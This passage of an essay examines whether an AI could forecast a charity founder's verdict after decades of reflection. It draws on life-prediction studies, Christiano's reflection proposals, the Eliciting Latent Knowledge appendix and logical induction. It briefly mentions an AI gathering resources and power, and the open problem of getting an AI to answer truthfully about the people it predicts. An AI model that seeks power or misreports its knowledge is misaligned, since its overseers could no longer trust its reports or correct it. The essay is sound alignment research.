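In 2009, PhilPapers asked 727 people, most of them professional philosophers, to predict the results of its survey of philosophers' views. The professionals' predictions were quite inaccurate, so knowing the arguments well is evidently not enough to predict which views other people hold.

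The psychologist Theodore Newcomb surveyed the political attitudes of women at Bennington College in Vermont in the 1930s, and researchers questioned many of them again around 1960 and in 1984, a span almost as long as the founder's deliberation. Many had come from conservative families, became more liberal at college and were still liberal in the later surveys. That looks more like Pólya's urn, where early events have lasting effects, than like a steady return to an attractor. Newcomb thought the views lasted partly because many of the women had chosen husbands and friends who shared them. A founder thinking alone would have no one to reinforce her views.

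### Predicting how lives turn out

Attempts to predict other things about people's lives over several years have mostly gone badly. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. They also had the outcomes for half of the families, which made the task easier than a true forecast.

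The organisers scored the predictions on the remaining families by R², where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be if the average were predicted for everyone. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother at the child's birth and one about the outcome at age nine, did almost as well as the best entries.

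The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than the best predictions were to the actual outcomes. If ten different algorithms all predicted that the founder would choose the hospital, they might all be missing the same information.

Odds can be accurate even when R² is low. Suppose 5% of similar families lose their homes and nothing in the data shows which ones. Then 5% is the best forecast for every family, and its R² is zero. The founder's AI can act on odds like these, provided they are accurate.

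For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families to find out why the predictions failed. The later version, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), concludes that we should expect unpredictability in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. In *Can the path of a child’s life* (Nautilus), Lundberg distinguishes errors that come from imperfect learning from errors that no algorithm could avoid using the available data, such as those caused by a parent's unexpected death.

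That distinction makes the result less discouraging for the founder's AI. Nobody can evict the founder during fifty years of undisturbed thought, and if the definition fixes her surroundings, the AI knows every outside event in advance. A surprising new argument could still change her course as abruptly as a death in the family changes a child's. But the argument would come from her own thinking, so the AI could in principle predict it if it knew her in enough detail.

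Newer studies have used more data and larger models. In a Dutch competition, 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) describes the two sources they could use, a wide-ranging survey and government records for the whole population. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports the results using a score called F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. If both shares are 76%, F1 is 0.76.

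| Data | Best F1 | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.86–0.94 |
| Population registers | 0.59 | 0.88–0.96 |

The researchers estimated the ceiling on accuracy by simulating the chance involved in conception and pregnancy. The best predictions fell well short of it, so chance in reproduction can't explain all the errors. Transformers and a large language model did no better than older statistical methods. Records on the entire population also gave no better predictions than the much smaller survey, possibly because surveys can include questions about what people want. If so, the founder's AI might learn more from an hour of her answers to the right questions than from decades of her bank statements.

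*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) extends the test from six outcomes to hundreds, all from the same long-running survey. The researchers trained thousands of models for each outcome, and the models still predicted poorly. Poor prediction was therefore not limited to the outcomes Salganik and colleagues chose.

Models can now use a wider range of information. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) turns official records into written life histories, so that language models can read them despite changes in how officials coded the data. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on life events written as text. Users can give it someone's early life and a later outcome and ask how the two might connect. The founder's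 AI could ask how someone like her might come to choose the institute, but a plausible story wouldn't tell it how likely she was to make that choice.

### What observation cannot settle

People who become miserable may stop answering questionnaires. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people fall into despair, and 40% of them answer the final survey, compared with 80% of everyone else. The survey reaches 80 people in despair and 640 others, so despair appears to affect 11% of people instead of 20%. If despair also changes people's values, the study will make values look more stable than they are. The philosophers who answered both PhilPapers surveys might also differ from those who answered only one. The Mars crew answered every questionnaire, but the space agencies had chosen them partly for their health, so the crew's results may not apply to an ordinary charity founder.

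Long-lasting moods also come with circumstances that could affect a person's views directly. An Antarctic winter brings darkness, cold and the same few companions. Someone who spends years in despair may also have lost a job or a marriage, and either could change what she thinks charity is for. Experimenters can separate mood from circumstance by randomly exposing some people to a bad smell, but they could not ethically assign people to ten years of despair.

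In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion favoured theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Years of studying the arguments may have persuaded the specialists, or believers may have been more likely to choose the subject. A forecaster therefore can't infer from these figures how decades of thinking about God would affect a particular atheist's views.

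Aging also makes it harder to use studies of people to predict an emulation. Anyone who has thought about a question for fifty years has aged fifty years too, with a different body and perhaps fewer living friends. An emulation need not age, so the AI would have to separate the effects of thinking from the effects of growing old, which have always occurred together in people.

If the founder asked for two centuries of reflection instead of fifty years, even a perfect record of every human life would contain no example of anyone reflecting for that long. The AI could learn from many people how views change between the ages of 60 and 70, but it would have nobody to compare her with in her 150th year of reflection.

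## Replacing one long forecast with many short ones, and checking the result

Nobody has reflected undisturbed for decades, so an AI has no records to check a fifty-year forecast against. It could instead predict what the founder will think tomorrow, then what that person will think the day after, and so on. Each step would be a short prediction of a kind that people can test. Christiano moved towards a scheme like this in 2021, after years of debate about his 2012 proposal, in which a hypothetical person deliberates with unlimited computing power.

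### Whether reflection settles down

In a LessWrong discussion of the 2012 proposal, Christiano said he would let the reflection run long enough for people to expect that it had converged adequately. The AI would then only need to predict what happens as the deliberators reflect, without a theory of how their minds work. Convergence would also make the stopping rule less important. If the founder's view has stopped changing by year forty, the AI will get the same verdict from her in year fifty as in year sixty.

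But a deliberation can settle even if nobody can predict where. In the Pólya's urn model of the founder's arguments, the share favouring the institute always approaches a fixed value, but that value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. Every founder in this model eventually stops changing her mind, yet at the start nobody could have more than a 50% chance of predicting her verdict. Forecasting her verdict requires the stronger kind of convergence that an attractor provides.

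Christiano didn't claim that people have fixed values that would guarantee this. In the same discussion, he suggested one simple model in which people have conflicting preferences about their own preferences, and these develop in a path-dependent way as people reflect. He expected real people to be messier than this model.

Wei Dai, who has debated these proposals with Christiano for years, worried that nobody understands how or why long deliberation leads to good results. He thought that a person deliberating alone would very probably get stuck or go badly wrong, and that groups often do too. Civilisation seems to make progress in the very long run, but he considered this process fragile and thought nobody knows how to preserve it or reproduce it artificially. Getting stuck is also a form of convergence. If the founder made up her mind in year twelve and never reconsidered, she would pass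 any test that checked only whether her views were still changing.

### What counts as nearly right

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that predicting a very long deliberation was worth exploring, but that an exact prediction might take too much computation. They also thought it was hard to define a valid "approximate prediction" without specifying the AI's goal in some other way.

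Suppose the founder's verdict is a thirty-page spending plan. One forecast matches it word for word, except that it names the institute wherever the plan names the hospital. Another says in completely different words that she would pay for the hospital. Which forecast is closer depends on whether we compare the wording or where the money goes. To choose the right comparison, the AI must already know something about what matters to her, which is what it was using the forecast to learn.

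Christiano also assumed that exact prediction was infeasible. He argued that the AI should choose by expected score, as the founder's AI did when it kept the money, rather than try to reproduce the output. This method needs no separate measure of how close a prediction is to the real output, because an error matters only as much as it changes the scores, and the scores come from the deliberation.

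That seems to me a good answer to the objection, but it doesn't explain how the AI would get accurate odds. The same critic argued that the AI would face an arbitrary program that would take far too much computation to run and had no known structure to exploit. Christiano agreed that no known technique could make an AI pursue a goal defined so abstractly. In a later discussion, he pointed out that existing methods can make *calibrated* predictions about people, meaning that things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. These methods use far less computing power than a human brain, while a perfect imitation would probably need far more. But people have tested such predictions on ordinary human behaviour, not on someone who has spent centuries with an unlimited computer.

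### Protecting a deliberation and predicting it

The "long reflection" is a proposal that humanity first make itself safe and then take a very long time to decide what to do with its future. Someone would have to keep out harmful influences, such as disasters, without keeping out helpful ones, such as good new arguments. Steven0461, a LessWrong commenter, guessed that any intelligence able to do this would understand human values well enough to skip much of the reflection and calculate its result.

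In Steven0461's example, someone complains that it is unfair for him to have less influence on the reflection just because he hates posting on Facebook. If the protectors adjust the process for every reasonable complaint like this, the reflection may merely reproduce a result they could have worked out themselves. If they don't, an undesirable process may determine the future.

The argument works better for some influences than for others. A chess arbiter can prevent cheating without knowing who will win, and a guard could protect the founder from bribery without knowing which application she would prefer. But if the guard has to decide whether her despair is an illness to treat or a lesson about what depressed patients go through, the guard must take a position on part of the question she is trying to answer. Even then, the rest of her deliberation could take a lot of computation to predict.

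### A chain of people who might really exist

Dai asked Christiano what problem the 2021 version was meant to solve. Christiano recalled Dai's objection to the 2012 version, that an AI able to acquire power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. He also mentioned a smaller concern, that the hypothetical people in the 2012 version would be very unlike real ones and so might reach worse, or at least different, conclusions.

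The new version is in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center. It begins with the founder as she is today. Her AI considers the different people she might be tomorrow, depending on what it does, and answers her questions about how each of them is getting on. She picks the one she would most trust to make decisions, normally a version of herself, although she could pick someone wiser. The AI then predicts whom that person would pick, and so on down the chain. It takes the action today that it predicts the last person would like best.

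Each choice in the chain is meant to be easy. If one of tomorrow's founders has eaten and the other has missed a meal, today's founder will probably prefer the one who has eaten, without having to work out where either would lead in a century. Later members of the chain will have learned more, so they can judge questions she doesn't yet understand.

The AI has to keep people safe, gain resources and influence they could use in many ways, and wait for them to work out what they want. It can do this without predicting in any detail what people in the distant future will think. *Eliciting latent knowledge* argues that an AI competing for power would have to make similar long-range predictions anyway, since it would be gathering resources for its own future copies.

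For the founder, this would usually mean keeping the money until she knows more. The chain therefore avoids most of the forecasting problem when she loses little by waiting. It helps much less if both applications expire on Friday and no later opportunity will be as good. Keeping the money would then amount to rejecting both applications, so the AI would again need to estimate the odds of what she would eventually conclude.

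Dai replied that the chain might lead to a person in a very improbable future. For example, if everyone in the chain picks her favourite of ten equally likely tomorrows, after ten days the chain has reached a future with a probability of one in ten billion. An AI can pursue power by predicting only likely futures, so it may never learn to predict the others. Christiano answered that he imagined delegating to people very similar to, and ideally indistinguishable from, those who will actually exist. He also worried about people in strange circumstances, partly because they would be hard for an AI to reason about.

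How far this answers Dai depends on why the favourite future was improbable. If the AI can bring it about, say by locking a door, it becomes likely once the AI decides to do so. But the AI can't arrange a future that depends on a lucky meeting resolving the founder's doubts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests having each person choose between probability distributions over people instead of between particular people. The founder would then have to accept an action's unlucky tomorrows along with its lucky ones. The appendix leaves open how to combine the choices of the people in a distribution.

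Dai also asked how the AI would get advice about today from the last person in the chain, who would be busy with her own life. If the AI put a copy of her in a virtual room and explained the situation, the copy would know she wasn't in the real world, which the new version was supposed to avoid. Christiano would rather ask each person only what she wants her own future to look like, but he admitted that this might not fully work. If the founder realises in year thirty that her AI made a serious mistake in year one, she might still say that everything is fine, because reporting the mistake would lead the AI to choose a different action in year one, and the person she has become would never exist.

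The scheme also assumes that the AI will truthfully answer questions about the people it predicts, and *Eliciting latent knowledge* presents this as an unsolved problem. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, note that honesty may be especially hard to achieve when the questions concern things hidden from the person asking. The founder's questions are of this kind when they concern people who don't exist yet.

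### A hundred links at 99 per cent

*Eliciting latent knowledge* accepts that small errors at each step could send the chain off the rails, and compares it to a bucket brigade, a line of people passing buckets of water from hand to hand. Suppose each link has a 99% chance of passing on everything that matters, errors are independent and nobody ever corrects one. The chance that 100 links all succeed is

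0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

With one link per month, fifty years takes 600 links, and the chance of getting through all of them drops to 0.24%. To raise that chance to 90%, each link could fail only about once in 5,700 times.

These numbers change a lot if later links can repair earlier errors. Suppose that whenever the chain is off course, each new link has a 10% chance of putting it right. The probability that the chain is on course then settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, and is about the same after 100 links as after 600. It depends on how fast the links repair errors compared with how fast they make them, and hardly on the length of the chain.

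But people who look for mistakes sometimes "correct" things that were right. If each link also has a 5% chance of abandoning a sound position in this way, the long-run probability falls from 91% to 63%. *implementing our considered judgment*, an essay about building good answers out of short periods of human thought, compares this danger to computing on unreliable hardware. The essay suggests, on intuition, that careful people can remove errors faster than they introduce them. This isn't automatic, since the late steps of the small reasoning models reversed nearly as many right answers as they fixed wrong ones.

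The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, because every link is the same person or someone very like her. Suppose that 99% of founders never make a certain mistake and the other 1% always make it. Each link still succeeds 99% of the time, but so does a whole chain of 100 links, which would succeed only 37% of the time if errors were independent. For the other 1%, adding later links wouldn't help, since each would repeat the mistake. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the chain's reliability when nobody corrects errors, and may overestimate it when people do.

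*Eliciting latent knowledge* defends the chain by pointing out that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow and can only hope that this leads somewhere good. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the chain adds a new danger, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has to predict where the chain ends.

### Rested links and slow drift

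Short links could prevent some boredom. The people in Christiano's revised chain live in the real world with an AI looking after them, so they don't have to spend fifty years alone with one question. They can also choose successors who are rested and content, if the AI can find a way to bring those successors about.

*Implementing our considered judgment* goes further and removes the long deliberation. A person spends a few days on a question and can ask an oracle any related question. The oracle's answer is whatever she would have said after spending a few days on that related question, with access to the same oracle. For example, to find out whether White can win a chess game, she asks about the position after each possible move, and those answers depend in turn on answers about later positions. The reasoning can go extremely deep even though nobody works for more than a few days.

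The best length for a link depends on where the errors come from. Suppose every handover has a 0.01% chance of losing something important, because the notes are incomplete or the next person misreads them. Fatigue adds a risk that grows with the square of the link's length, from 0.0001% for one day to 0.01% for ten days and 1% for a hundred. The chance of getting through fifty years without an error is then about 69% with ten-day links, but only about 16% with one-day or hundred-day links. One-day links avoid nearly all the fatigue but require 18,250 handovers.

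Resting people between links doesn't help with changes too slow to notice in any one link. Suppose the founder's score on the 0-to-100 scale of how strongly she favours the institute moves by 0.1 points a month. If the direction is random each month, the movements mostly cancel, and after 600 months her score is typically only about 2.4 points from where it started. If every movement is in the same direction, her score has moved 60 points. In both cases, each month's founder sees almost no difference between herself and the next month's founder.

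She could compare herself with the founder of ten years ago, and a steady drift would show up as a gap of 12 points. But ten years of learning might also move her by 12 points, so she couldn't tell from the gap whether she should have changed.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* discusses a similar problem with manipulation. A brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advert for someone to watch, and five years later the viewer devotes his life to making paperclips. He can't find anything wrong with the reasoning that led him there. Before watching, however, he would have had no preference between that advert and many others, and nearly all the versions of him who saw the others think the paperclips are a bad idea. The paper proposes trusting what most of these versions conclude, which doesn't require anyone to understand how the advert worked.

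This remedy fails when the same thing affects most versions. In another example from the appendix, people breathe air slightly different from what they evolved to breathe, and it drives them mad too slowly for an observer to notice. If the AI considers many possible atmospheres, most versions go mad, so the average verdict is mad too. The appendix suggests giving more weight to conditions like those in which people have always lived. This weighting would count against fifty years of solitude, and would be a reason to distrust the founder's verdict even if every simulated version of her agreed.

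### Odds on a computation too long to run

Part of the AI's uncertainty about the founder is uncertainty about the result of a fixed calculation. Even with a perfect emulation of the founder, a real AI would not know how the deliberation ends. Standard probability theory gives little guidance about putting 70% on such a result, because it assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of what he believes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this kind of reasoner with Alexei, an imaginary video-game player who can hold the entire game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows exactly what each sequence of button presses would do.

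In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a theory of such odds called *logical induction*. It works like a betting market. Each mathematical claim has a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability, and a share in the claim pays 1 if the claim is true. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can carry out reasonably fast. A market is a logical inductor if none of these traders can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

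Suppose every program in an endless list is easy to write down, far too slow to run, and would eventually output "hospital". If the price of "program *n* outputs hospital" stayed well below 1 as the list went on, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying shares in those statements. So the price on day *n* must approach 1 as *n* grows, however long program *n* takes to run. If instead 70% of the programs output "hospital" and no fast strategy can tell which ones, the prices approach 0.7. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm and proved that it meets these guarantees, though it is far too slow to use.

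This shows that well-founded odds on unfinished computations are possible in principle. But all the guarantees apply only in the limit. Anyone could replace the prices on the first trillion days with nonsense, and the market would still be a logical inductor. The founder asks one question and needs the answer by Friday, so the guarantees don't cover the odds she gets.

The calibration guarantee also depends on how soon the answers arrive. If the market learns the answer to each question before it has to price the next one, its average error shrinks to zero. But if answers arrive much later, as they would for an AI making fifty-year forecasts, the average error is only guaranteed to keep returning close to zero, and it may move away in between.

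### Checking forecasts before the end

One participant in the LessWrong discussion of the 2012 proposal preferred short-term predictions about people because they can be checked. If a method for working out someone's ultimate values is wrong, people may never discover the mistake, but anyone can compare a prediction about next week with what happens. The founder's AI could make a hundred predictions about her opinions next month, each with 90% confidence, and see whether about ninety come true.

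*implementing our considered judgment* builds such checks into the system. For each question, there is a 99% chance that the machine predicts the person's answer and a 1% chance that she works on it herself. The checks also train the machine. If the machine makes 100 independent mistakes, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets checked.

A high score on these checks can still mean very little. The essay gives the example of a machine that answers 99.999% of random questions correctly but is useless, because 99.999% of random questions are meaningless and it fails on all the others. The essay proposes drawing the test questions from those the machine has to answer. This removes the meaningless questions, but the machine could still get a few wrong, including the one question on which the choice between the hospital and the institute depends.

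We can also test long-range forecasts against one another. If the AI gives the hospital 70% today but expects to give it 80% after simulating one more month, it should already be giving it 80%. So across many people, the forecasts shouldn't tend to move in a predictable direction, and they shouldn't move too much either. For a calibrated forecaster who starts at 70%, the squared changes between then and the final verdict add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average. A change of ten percentage points contributes 0.01, so an AI whose forecasts typically moved that much every month for five years would total about 0.6 and would be overreacting.

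These tests can expose a bad forecaster without anyone knowing the verdict, but a bad forecaster can also pass them. An AI that gave the hospital 70% for every founder and never changed its forecast would pass both tests until the verdicts arrived, even if the true figure were 20%.

Good results over short periods have a similar weakness. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 people for a year each, and none of them abandons a deeply held value. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence that the yearly rate is below 0.3%. If the rate stayed constant, a person's chance of abandoning such a value within fifty years would be at most 14%. But all 1,000 observations come from a first year of reflection, so they provide no evidence about a change that begins in year twenty. Detecting such a change would take decades of observation.

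Fast emulations could shorten the wait. The AI could run ten emulated founders through the full fifty years under slightly different conditions and compare their verdicts directly with its forecast. But if the true figure were 70%, an estimate from only ten runs would typically be off by about 14 percentage points either way. The runs would also create five hundred years of the experience that the AI was trying to avoid simulating.
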